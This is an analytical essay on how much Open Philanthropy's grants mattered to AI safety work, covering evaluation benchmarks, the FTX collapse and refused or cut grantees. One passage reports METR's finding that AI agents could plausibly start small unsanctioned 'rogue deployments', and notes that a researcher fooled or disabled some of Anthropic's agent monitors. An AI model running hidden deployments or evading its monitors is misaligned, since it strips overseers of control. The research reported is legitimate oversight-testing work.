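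Open Philanthropy funded two other hacking tests under the same call as Stanford's. It gave $2.08 million to New York University, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, and $1.72 million to a group at the University of Maryland, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Maryland — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. The three tests cost about $6.7 million in total. If Open Philanthropy had refused Stanford, developers might have adopted one of the others, but without Open Philanthropy, all three teams would have needed another donor.

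Anthropic has tested successive versions of Claude on Cybench. AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task when given 30 attempts, and that Claude Mythos Preview then solved them all on the first attempt. By then, Anthropic had concluded that Cybench could no longer track progress. AI models had gone from solving 11-minute tasks to solving the hardest one in the set in less than two years.

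### LAB-Bench: a test of biology research

The March 2024 grant under the same call went to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to build AI systems that can do scientific research. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* lists the grant as $2.95 million over two years. FutureHouse used the money to create LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions. They test whether a model can find a fact in a research paper, read a graph, look up a database entry, find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or plan how to copy a piece of DNA and insert it into a cell.

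Most biologists use these skills for harmless purposes, but safety testers care about them because someone trying to make a dangerous virus would need many of them too. A high score is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Open Philanthropy also supported more direct evidence by funding SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to compare AI models' scores on a virology test with those of human experts working in groups.

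OpenAI and Anthropic both used LAB-Bench. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now score nearly perfectly, or better than people, on parts of LAB-Bench, including the DNA questions. Database questions remain difficult. The original questions were mostly multiple choice, which made them easy to mark but also easier to guess. OpenAI had already rewritten the questions about laboratory procedures so that models had to produce their own answers.

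LABBench2 makes similar changes throughout. It has more than 1,900 tasks, and it may give a model a whole paper or only a question, whereas LAB-Bench provided the relevant figure. In the hardest DNA tasks, the model must write a complete procedure, which software simulates to check whether it would work. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and type of task. So the skills LAB-Bench measured still matter, but only the harder version can tell the best models apart.

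FutureHouse would probably have built a similar test without Open Philanthropy, because it needed to know whether its own systems were improving. The grant may have made LAB-Bench larger or brought it out sooner. Laurent and colleagues want LABBench2 to help people develop better AI tools for biology, which creates a problem for a safety funder because a test that detects dangerous skills also gives developers a target.

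### The companies' own need for testers

AI companies would have tested for hacking and biology skills anyway. They need to know what a model can do before they sell it, and a model that helps a customer's attackers is bad for business. OpenAI had its own capture-the-flag tests before Cybench came out. It has since created a test of biology research, and *LifeSciBench*, its paper on the test, discusses LAB-Bench as earlier work.

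The companies also hire outside testers, and by 2026 there was a market for this work. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, a testing company, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments. In June, Irregular released a test of whether a model can, for example, take control of a remote computer or reach a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI have also been developing hacking tests.

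A company that tests its own model decides how much to publish, and a testing company it hires has a reason not to upset its client. OpenAI did not release its early hacking tests, so nobody else could run them on a competitor's model. Cybench published its tasks and the code for checking answers. A market for private testing might not have produced a public test like this.

Some of the companies' demand for testing also came from METR. In September 2023, while still part of ARC, it promoted responsible scaling policies, under which a company measures its models' dangerous abilities and strengthens its safeguards as those abilities grow. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea, and they have to run evaluations to follow them. Companies would have done some testing without METR, but their demand is not a wholly separate explanation.

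### The UK AI Security Institute and other governments

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that outside testing didn't need Open Philanthropy. The British government started it in late 2023 and funds it. The institute employs its own researchers and tests leading models before release. Like OpenAI, it already had its own private capture-the-flag tests when Cybench came out.

The institute also tracks how long a hacking task AI models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even that trend predicted. A newer version of Mythos later completed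 all of the institute's simulated attacks. Policymakers would have learned from these results that AI hacking skills were improving fast even if Cybench had never existed.

But the institute has some ties to groups that Open Philanthropy supported. Some of its staff took BlueDot Impact's courses, which Open Philanthropy funded. It has used METR's data to check how well automated monitors catch bad behavior by AI models, and it is one of METR's donors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that at least one government unit uses METR's software for running large numbers of tests.

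Other governments seem to need more outside help. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave Apart Research $200,000 to test whether AI models manipulate people. The European AI Office needed the results before its new powers took effect in August. Coefficient Giving supports similar work at a larger scale. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists a $10 million grant from September 2025.

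These ties suggest that public institutes would have started more slowly without nonprofits to learn from. They don't make the institutes dependent on Open Philanthropy, because governments could have hired more staff and written more of their own tests. Hacking and biology tests would most likely exist today in any case, because companies and governments both had strong reasons to want them. Research on whether models deceive their developers had fewer paying customers in 2023, so philanthropy probably mattered more to it.

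### Evaluation would have come later, but how much later?

If companies and governments would eventually have paid for outside testing, Open Philanthropy mainly helped it start sooner. The ARC team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and the British institute opened that November. A new institute needs time to hire people and negotiate access, so without ARC, regular outside testing of leading models for dangerous abilities might have begun about a year later. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for only part of that year, since ARC had a fair chance of finding other funding to replace Open Philanthropy's grants.

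Some evaluation work can be delayed with little loss. METR is well known for showing in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months over six years. It could include much older models because they were still available to test, so if METR had opened a year later, it could still have reconstructed most of the trend.

A delay would have mattered more for advice to companies. ARC's team proposed responsible scaling policies before most AI companies had one, so it could influence their first drafts. A group founded in 2025 would have had to persuade companies to replace policies they had already announced.

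Early work also helped METR earn trust. In spring 2026 it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how the companies used them. It concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from a determined investigation. One of its researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled some of the systems that monitor its agents. Companies would probably not have given a new group this much access, though they might have given it to a government.

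The value of an early test is easier to estimate for Cybench, which was useful for roughly 18 months. If the same test had come out a year later, models would have solved everything in it within about six months, but the actual loss would have been smaller because a team choosing tasks in 2025 would have picked harder ones. The lasting loss would have been a public comparison of models in 2024 and early 2025, when they were quickly getting better at hacking and few other open tests were as difficult.

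### Are testers with the same funder independent of each other?

Apollo, FAR.AI, Epoch, RAND and the builders of Cybench and LAB-Bench have all received money from Open Philanthropy. Critics can reasonably object that if several of them agree a model is safe, their agreement is less reassuring than it would be among unconnected groups, because they may make the same mistakes even if none is biased toward the funder.

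Suppose two testers each miss a certain danger 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If each still misses it 20 percent of the time, but half of those misses come from a shared assumption that misleads both and the rest are unrelated, both will miss it about 11 percent of the time.

A dominant funder makes shared assumptions more likely because it decides which risks get money and helps train the people who study them. Open Philanthropy also had a close tie to one of the companies under test, because Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive when it funded ARC, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. This is a good reason for a tester of Anthropic's models to want other donors, though it doesn't show that Karnofsky influenced any evaluation.

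Having more donors solves only part of the problem. The SFF supports METR and FAR.AI for much the same reasons that Open Philanthropy funded similar groups, and researchers move between these organizations. In October 2026, METR published a study by one of its employees and one of Redwood's on OpenAI's internal monitoring. Two such researchers may approach a problem in the same way, regardless of who pays them. Testers with different training, such as security professionals at a commercial firm, would probably help more than another donor with the same concerns.

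Publishing tests also helps, because someone who distrusts the funder can run Cybench and check the result. The British institute has its own budget and tests, so its agreement with Apollo or FAR.AI is more informative than agreement between those two. Its agreement with METR is slightly less informative, because the institute helps fund METR and uses its data.

Dependence on AI companies may be a bigger threat to these groups' independence than dependence on a donor. METR, for example, can replace a donor, as its recent fundraising shows, but it has no substitute for a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between participating companies. One reader pointed out a footnote in which METR acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and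 that METR held back some unflattering statements to protect its working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions.

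## Rescue after the collapse of FTX

A donor rescues an organization by funding it when it is already running and would otherwise close. Another donor had funded its start, so the rescuer was necessary only for its survival. But the organization would not exist today if either donor had refused.

Many groups that lose money don't need rescuing in this sense, because they can cancel some hiring and carry on.

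Open Philanthropy had its biggest opportunity to rescue AI safety groups in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the field lost its second large donor.

### A second large donor

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main backer of the FTX Future Fund, which launched publicly in February 2022. Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the fund had made 262 grants and investments in about four months, worth roughly $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth $20 million. The fund counted conferences and student groups, which also led some people into AI safety, in a separate effective altruism category that totaled $34 million.

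Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in all of 2022. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had given about $53 million to AI safety since 2019, about $30 million of it in 2023. That leaves at most $23 million for 2019 through 2022, so the Future Fund had given nearly as much to AI safety in four months as SFF had in those four years.

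The fund's largest AI grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant from language models, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for work on alignment theory. AI Impacts was to get up to $250,000 to repeat a survey on when AI will outperform people. Many other grants went to individuals. More than 100 people each had a budget to give away, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. One law student chose biosecurity policy over a law firm because a grant came through in a day.

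The Future Fund had its own money, but its judgment was not wholly independent of Open Philanthropy's. Nick Beckstead, who ran it, had previously led Open Philanthropy's AI safety grantmaking. His team expected that the best grants its own staff found "would largely get funded anyway." An open call attracted more than 1,700 applications, but most of the promising ones came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. For much of 2022, then, a good AI safety group could often ask two large donors for money, and either might have funded it if the other had refused.

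Open Philanthropy also lowered its standard for grants because it expected FTX's money to last. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) admits that his organization had "very wrongly" predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. His example of a grant made under the lower standard is the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an events venue in Oxford that Open Philanthropy later asked the owner to sell. Some groups may therefore have received an Open Philanthropy grant partly because of FTX, even if FTX never paid them anything.

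### Unpaid promises and money nobody dared to spend

The Future Fund's staff resigned in November (Beckstead et al., *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*). Some grantees had received none of the money the fund had promised them, and others only part of it. Some had already hired people or made other plans that depended on the unpaid money.

Grantees with FTX money in the bank had a different problem, because the people who administer a bankruptcy can try to recover payments the company made beforehand, known as clawback, and share the money among its creditors. Some grantees also felt the money belonged to FTX's customers, whatever their legal obligations. A group could therefore have enough money for a year's salaries but be afraid to spend it.

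A commenter on *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned that returning the money could also complicate an American grantee's taxes. If a grant counted as self-employment income in 2022 and the grantee returned it in 2023, the income and the matching loss would fall in different tax years.

One commenter proposed that Open Philanthropy guarantee these grants, paying only if a grantee had to return the money. This might have been much cheaper than replacing the grants. If a $100,000 grant had a 20 percent chance of being clawed back, a guarantee would cost $20,000 on average. But another commenter pointed out that insurance can attract lawsuits, since a graduate student with no money is hardly worth suing unless a wealthy foundation has promised to cover the student's losses. Open Philanthropy did not offer guarantees.

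Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community, except for urgent grants that seemed clearly good enough. A group that had lost its FTX money, and whose case was reasonable but not clearly good enough, could therefore be unable to get money from either of its large donors in the same month.

### Open Philanthropy's call for applications

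Within a week of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees in those three areas to apply for replacement funding. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* covers people whose promised money had not arrived, people who wanted to set aside the money they had received, and those affected indirectly, such as anyone an FTX grantee had planned to fund. Groups with plenty of savings could apply too. Open Philanthropy used a short form and asked for material that applicants had already sent to the Future Fund.

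Open Philanthropy said it would judge applications by its usual standard, which it expected to raise, and warned that it might reject a sizable fraction. It did not promise to take over FTX's commitments, but said it would consider the benefits of stability. This could favor an existing group over a new one with an equally good plan, because closing a group and starting another wastes time and breaks up its staff. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer most applicants within six weeks and urgent ones sooner.

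It is unclear how many people applied or how much Open Philanthropy paid in total. A reader who asked about the grants five months later got no public reply. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists the program among the year's highlights without giving a total, and his 2024 review says only that Open Philanthropy "stepped in to help some" of the affected organizations. Open Philanthropy published one sum, $753,162 for individuals who needed help changing careers. At $25,000 each, that would have supported about 30 people. Open Philanthropy lists grants to organizations on separate pages.

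Ajeya Cotra, who had just started making Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, spent her first few months working on these applications full-time. Most of the applications she handled came from university researchers. Professors who lose a grant usually keep their jobs, so in many of these cases Open Philanthropy was probably saving a project or a student's position. Independent nonprofits were the organizations most likely to close, because they had no university to support them.

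### A higher standard for everyone

Open Philanthropy lifted its pause around the end of December. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains how it set its new standard. Senior staff ranked nearly all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's donors had made. They compared grants by asking which of two they would make if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and chose a cutoff that Open Philanthropy could afford to maintain for decades.

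About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's recent grants, by dollar value, would have met the new standard outright. Another 30 percent would have met it under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent would have been funded, and he expected to end support for more groups than usual. Staff sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next million, so a group could qualify for its core budget but not for its expansion.

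The case for a higher standard assumes that each extra dollar in a field does less good than the one before. Open Philanthropy usually assumes logarithmic returns, which means the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/F, where F is the field's total funding. If expected funding falls from $50 billion to $20 billion, the next dollar does 2.5 times as much good, because better projects are going without money. Berger says the loss of the Future Fund cut Open Philanthropy's own forecast by more than half. A funder that can now choose among better projects should stop funding some it would have accepted before.

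The collapse of FTX was only one reason for the change. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and more people were seeking grants.

Under the higher standard, rescuing one group could mean that another lost its funding. Suppose Open Philanthropy has enough money left for one more grant. It funds an FTX grantee whose work produces 12 units of value and drops one of its own grantees, whose work produces 10. The rescued group exists because of the grant, but the field gains only 2 units compared with renewing the other grant.

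Open Philanthropy could have afforded to save more groups. It could have roughly doubled its spending under the new standard and still had enough money for about 20 years. Some commenters thought this far too cautious, since Open Philanthropy believed transformative AI might arrive within a decade or two. Open Philanthropy replied that it wanted money in reserve for a later period when the dangers would be clearer, and that even a modest chance of slower progress was a reason not to spend everything early. It also did not think the next-best grants on its list were good enough. When it refused an FTX grantee, it generally did so to keep the money for something better, now or later.

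### What happened to the grantees

Redwood Research had the largest documented loss among AI safety labs. The $6.6 million it never received equaled about half its 2022 spending. But Open Philanthropy gave it grants both before and after the collapse, and Redwood spent almost as much in 2023 as in 2022. The missing money may have contributed to its later contraction, but Redwood doesn't seem to have been close to shutting down in the months after FTX failed.

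According to Longterm Wiki, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR, disclosed that it had received money from FTX. Open Philanthropy's second grant to the center dates from the month FTX collapsed. That timing is consistent with a rescue, but the grant could also have been an ordinary renewal.

SFF gave AI Impacts $341,000 in 2023, more than the Future Fund had offered for the survey. SFF has also supported Ought, so both groups had a donor other than FTX and Open Philanthropy. But an SFF grant several months later would not have helped a group that had already run out of money.

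Some smaller projects ended. Oliver Z of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, confirmed that a competition had lost its funding because of the collapse. Losses like this rarely show up in an organization's accounts because the organization itself survives.

### Would anyone else have saved them?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was the most obvious alternative. It had a system for fast grants, and *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* mentions many recent emails from organizations that needed money quickly. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* describes about 20 volunteers with a combined budget of roughly $4 million. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, doubled the volunteers' budgets after the collapse. The nonprofit Nonlinear offered emergency funding, and others tried crowdfunding or helped people who had lost grants look for jobs.

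*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts $8.5 million to $9.7 million from four new sources in 2023, spread over several causes, and says that probably not all of it was additional. SFF's AI safety giving grew by much more. It gave $30 million in 2023, more than in the previous four years combined, and the increase may have been as large as the Future Fund's known AI grants. But SFF did not simply take over those grants. For example, it gave $882,000 to Apollo Research, which opened after FTX failed.

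A rescued group with several months of savings might have survived without Open Philanthropy, probably with fewer staff. A group with only enough money to last through December would have needed to win one of the small emergency grants. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much cash each group had in November 2022 and which other donors it had approached.

Open Philanthropy's cooperation with other donors makes the credit harder to assign. It invited large donors to help pay for the rescue or to take over particular applications. Stern, an Open Philanthropy employee, described the first option as "effectively funging us," meaning a donor's contribution would mostly save Open Philanthropy money. So another donor might have paid for part of a rescue that Open Philanthropy appeared to fund, and a group with no Open Philanthropy grant might have survived because Open Philanthropy referred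 its application to another donor.

Karnofsky's ranking compared FTX's grants with Open Philanthropy's own, so it could help show which FTX grantees Open Philanthropy might have funded if the Future Fund had never existed. When a reader asked for the full list, some grantees offered to have their own tiers published. Others objected that people would treat a judgment of one grant as a judgment of the whole organization.

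The Future Fund's short life shows that dependence on Open Philanthropy changed quickly. Before 2022, few would have expected another donor to approach Open Philanthropy's level of AI safety spending within months. A group that won an Open Philanthropy grant in the summer of 2022 may have had a good alternative, but by the following spring an equally good group may have had none. Even in the summer, the alternative was riskier than it looked, because a group funded by FTX instead could have opened on time and run out of money by the end of the year.

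Open Philanthropy therefore also helped groups it had not yet funded, because they could apply to it if their main donor failed. Without it, more of the field would probably have relied on FTX in 2022, and after the bankruptcy those groups would have competed for the few million dollars that SFF and smaller donors could pay out quickly.

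## Organizations it declined, stopped funding or cut

Groups that went without Open Philanthropy's money can show more directly than groups that received it whether other donors would replace that money. If such a group stayed about the same size, other donors must have been willing to fund it. If it shrank or closed, the lack of a grant may be the reason, depending on why the group didn't get one.

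### Five reasons for having no grant

A group may never have applied, either because it already had enough money or because its founders had heard that people like them get turned down. Its accounts would not show which reason was true.

If a group did apply, Open Philanthropy may have declined because its staff thought the work was weak or because they had no time to look into it. Other donors would probably also hesitate over weak work, so a group that failed after being turned down for that reason might have failed even with many donors to ask. A good proposal that the staff had no time to review should do better elsewhere.

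When a funder doesn't renew a grant, other donors may take this more seriously than an ordinary refusal, because the funder already knows the group well.

The couple who fund Open Philanthropy may also stop funding a type of work that their advisers still recommend. Such a cut, like the collapse of FTX, is good evidence of how replaceable the money was, because it isn't a judgment on the work. But whatever made the couple uncomfortable may also deter other donors.

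Lastly, a group can limit its own funding by turning down certain donors or deciding to stay small.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent most of its history on the mathematical theory of how to make very capable AI safe. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year but decided on a single grant of $500,000. Open Philanthropy described this as partly a "participation grant," in recognition of the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

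Open Philanthropy based the decision mostly on the merits of MIRI's research. It later explained that it had not been convinced by MIRI's approach and had found the technical quality of the research hard to judge. It also feared that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had made few other grants in the area.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One of the main reasons was that a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. If one reviewer's opinion could matter that much, a refusal on merit is weak evidence that the work was poor. Groups that were never reconsidered might have done work just as good.

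By 2020 MIRI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant up to then, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. Together with the rest of an earlier grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, about 60 percent of MIRI's planned budget. The other grants it announced that day were $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what MIRI had expected, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. If Open Philanthropy had refused that spring, MIRI would have had no obvious donor of similar size to turn to.

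A year later, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported a gift of cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. The anonymous donor allowed it to spend $2.5 million a year for four years and the rest in 2025. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. The two gifts came to about $20 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy was paying MIRI for 2020 and 2021 combined.

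These gifts arrived before Open Philanthropy's grant had run out, so the donors weren't responding to a refusal. The anonymous donor had also given MIRI about $1 million in 2017. But the money came from a boom in cryptocurrency prices, and if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding MIRI two years earlier, MIRI might have had to shrink before the gifts arrived.

The table combines figures from MIRI (2024) and MIRI (2025).

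| Year | MIRI's spending | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | MIRI's team was at its largest |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | MIRI had scaled back its research |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | It was hiring for communications and policy |
| 2025 | about $7.1 million | Its leaders published a bestselling book |
| 2026 | $8 million (middle estimate) | It planned to expand |

MIRI's spending fell by about 30 percent between 2020 and 2022 because it had chosen to scale back, not because it had lost a main donor. It started scaling back in late 2020, while Open Philanthropy was still funding it, because it had concluded that alignment research, including its own, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, and it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

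It is less clear how Open Philanthropy's support ended. MIRI says that thanks to the gifts of 2020 and 2021 it didn't need to raise money for some time, but it doesn't say whether it asked Open Philanthropy for another grant. Open Philanthropy may have decided against a renewal, or MIRI may never have applied for one.

By 2025 MIRI was raising money to campaign for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and it didn't know how many of its old donors would support this new work. It set a target of $6 million for its December fundraiser, its first in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $1.6 million in matching funds. Returning donors gave 62 percent of the direct donations, so MIRI still had supporters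 from its years as a research group.

In January 2026 another anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the target. Shortly afterward, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

MIRI didn't need Moskovitz's money to stay open. It had expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing, and the fundraiser and the anonymous gift alone brought that to about $16.3 million, enough for two years of planned spending. His gift mostly allows MIRI to hire more people and take on larger projects. It also makes MIRI dependent on one donor again, since he gave about 61 percent of the money it raised that winter, which also totaled $16.3 million. MIRI credits the gift to Moskovitz by name and doesn't mention Coefficient Giving, so Coefficient's staff may not have been involved.

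### What Good Ventures left in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes," which together received less than 5 percent of its yearly giving and less than 10 percent of the money in any one focus area. It said it was doing so because each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, and it had expanded into too many. It also said that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

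Good Ventures didn't name the areas. Judging from what grantees and staff wrote afterward, the areas included research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, the welfare of insects and wild animals, and the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clearer reasoning. Many of its members took the dangers of AI seriously before most scientists did.

A cut that is small for the donor could be very large for a grantee. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. A 5% cut would be $30 million. Lightcone's basic costs for 2026 were about $2 million, or a third of 1% of that estimated annual giving.

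Rethink Priorities, the think tank that had been Epoch's fiscal sponsor, described its losses in an answer to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Good Ventures had supported much of its work on insects, shrimp and wild animals over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund promised to keep the insect work going through 2026, but the other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money for its work on the possible sentience of AI systems, but had no long-term commitments. The writer thought the funding change had probably cost that work significant money too, but called this speculative.

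Most of the affected work at Rethink Priorities is outside AI safety, but it is a useful comparison because the same donor stopped funding several lines of work there for reasons unrelated to their quality. One found a new donor within months, and others didn't. Checking only whether the organization was still open would not reveal this difference.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone runs Lighthaven, an events venue in Berkeley, and LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI safety since long before the field was a profession. Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support in two steps, for different reasons.

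In 2023 Habryka asked Open Philanthropy to fund several projects. By his account, staff told him after about six months that they would fund only LessWrong, before they had asked what the other projects would cost. One of those was Lightspeed Grants, a system that would let donors other than Jaan Tallinn, the SFF's main backer, give money through a shared process. Habryka stopped working on it, in large part because of this decision.

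Habryka found the refusal especially frustrating because the project was meant to make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. He said that its staff, and people close to them, had discouraged him from such work for years. Another forum member thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for a system that gave away his own money, since a grant from Open Philanthropy would make it less independent. Habryka accepted that the refusal was "not a crazy decision." Moskovitz replied that he wanted more donors in the field too, and was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka.

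Good Ventures then stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone, according to an explanation from Lightcone quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. Lightcone believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong very much worth supporting. If so, the donors' preferences caused this cut. Lightcone had now lost two of its three biggest funders, leaving the SFF.

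Lightcone narrowly survived. Habryka wrote that it needed about $2 million to keep running through 2026, and that he expected to close it and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 in donations toward a goal of $2 million, about $57,000 above the $1.4 million minimum. The SFF offered to add 12.5 percent to the first $2.6 million, so most of the replacement money came from readers and other individual donors, whom Lightcone could reach because it runs a popular website. A research group with ten staff and no readers would have had a much harder time replacing its funding.

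In 2026 Habryka returned to the idea of a shared grant system with *Lightcone Commons*. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with similar rounds every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders matched it, and the tentative list of backers included Moskovitz, for about $5 million.

Moskovitz's money was among the first to support a project much like the one his advisers had declined three years before. If the two projects are similar enough, the refusal delayed the idea by about three years. New groups had fewer places to apply during that time, and some may have given up.

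### Did fear for reputation narrow what the funder could support?

Habryka believes the 2024 withdrawal was part of a wider change. By his account, Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, which limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. From then on, a good project had to carry an obviously low risk of embarrassment, not just a low one, because the staff had too little contact with Moskovitz to argue for exceptions.

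Habryka also objected to Good Ventures' description of the change as leaving certain areas, which might suggest that grantees would keep funding for their other work. He says several Open Philanthropy staff told him that a group doing any substantial work in an excluded area would generally lose all its funding. He gave Lightcone as an example, along with SPARC and ESPR, two summer camps that teach reasoning skills to talented teenagers. If he is right, the rule also affected groups that never lost a grant, because a group with one large donor has good reason to drop a project that might end all its funding.

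Moskovitz replied that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because his attention, energy and political influence were limited too, and every area he funded used some of each. He had tried to judge grants one by one, but couldn't predict from his first impressions which ones he would regret. He also felt responsible for what his money paid for, and didn't want to discover that he had given a platform to someone he loathed. He accepted that broad exclusions would make him miss some good opportunities, and preferred that to the old arrangement.

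This confirms part of Habryka's claim. Moskovitz didn't argue that the excluded groups did poor work, and he agreed that he had used broad categories. But a donor who objects to something, unlike one who fears criticism, would not want to support it even if nobody ever found out about the grant. Both motives seem to have played a part.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy replied more generally in late 2024 that it turned down the vast majority of opportunities it saw, for many reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. Often the staff thought the work was good but believed another funder would suit it better, or had other priorities that quarter. Over the previous year, they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. Those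 donors turned down most of the suggestions they received.

Muehlhauser's reply is a good reason not to infer a motive from every refusal, but it is a weaker answer to Habryka's complaint about Lightcone, where no one disputes the donors' role. The two also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka thought Good Ventures still supplied around 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that most of the projects Open Philanthropy had to pass to other donors never got funded. Muehlhauser rejected the 95 percent figure, especially for his own team. Habryka admitted that his claim about the projects was a guess, and wouldn't have been surprised if 60 percent of them had found money.

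Their sharpest disagreement was about groups that could talk to conservatives about AI policy. Good Ventures had indicated that it wasn't the right funder for some of this work. Muehlhauser said this made little difference, because other donors had millions of dollars ready and his team had found only a few projects worth recommending in years of searching. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own past choices. They could both be right about what they had seen, because if conservatives believe a funder won't support them, few will apply, and its staff will see few good proposals. We could test this by checking whether more good proposals appeared after the funder publicly changed its position.

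In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider research on the moral status of AI systems, a wider range of right-of-center policy work, and some work on the long-term future. It would judge most of these case by case. The funder didn't expect this to make a huge difference, since it was already working with other donors.

Some of Habryka's predictions also turned out to be too pessimistic. In 2024 he guessed, with considerable doubt, that Redwood Research could not get Open Philanthropy's money if it tried. Two years later Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for it. He had also named MIRI, which has since received Moskovitz's $10 million. He may still have been right about 2024, because the donors may have changed their minds since, perhaps partly because of criticism like his. But the exclusions were less permanent than he feared, and a group that could survive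 for two years had a chance of getting the money.

### Money that groups turned down or couldn't spend

Habryka wrote that the Alignment Research Center and METR had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants because of conflicts of interest involving their staff and Open Philanthropy's. METR's list of supporters doesn't include Open Philanthropy, which fits this account, though METR's published rules concern money from AI companies.

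He pointed out that these two well-known groups could attract donors easily and, by his estimate, took a very large share of the money that didn't come from Open Philanthropy. That left groups with no such conflict fewer other donors to ask. A strong group that gives up one donor's money to protect its independence may therefore make weaker groups more dependent on that donor.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, had more money than it could spend. Its researchers had studied the risks of advanced AI since before the field had a name, and in later years Open Philanthropy was its most important funder. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, wrote that it received £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. But the faculty had little capacity to handle hiring. From 2020 it stopped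 the institute from hiring or raising money, and a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent.

Habryka included the institute among the groups that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money by 2024. That may be true, but lack of money did not close it, so the funder's change of direction does not explain the closure. Open Philanthropy's grants could also do less for the institute than their size suggests, because its host wouldn't let it hire.

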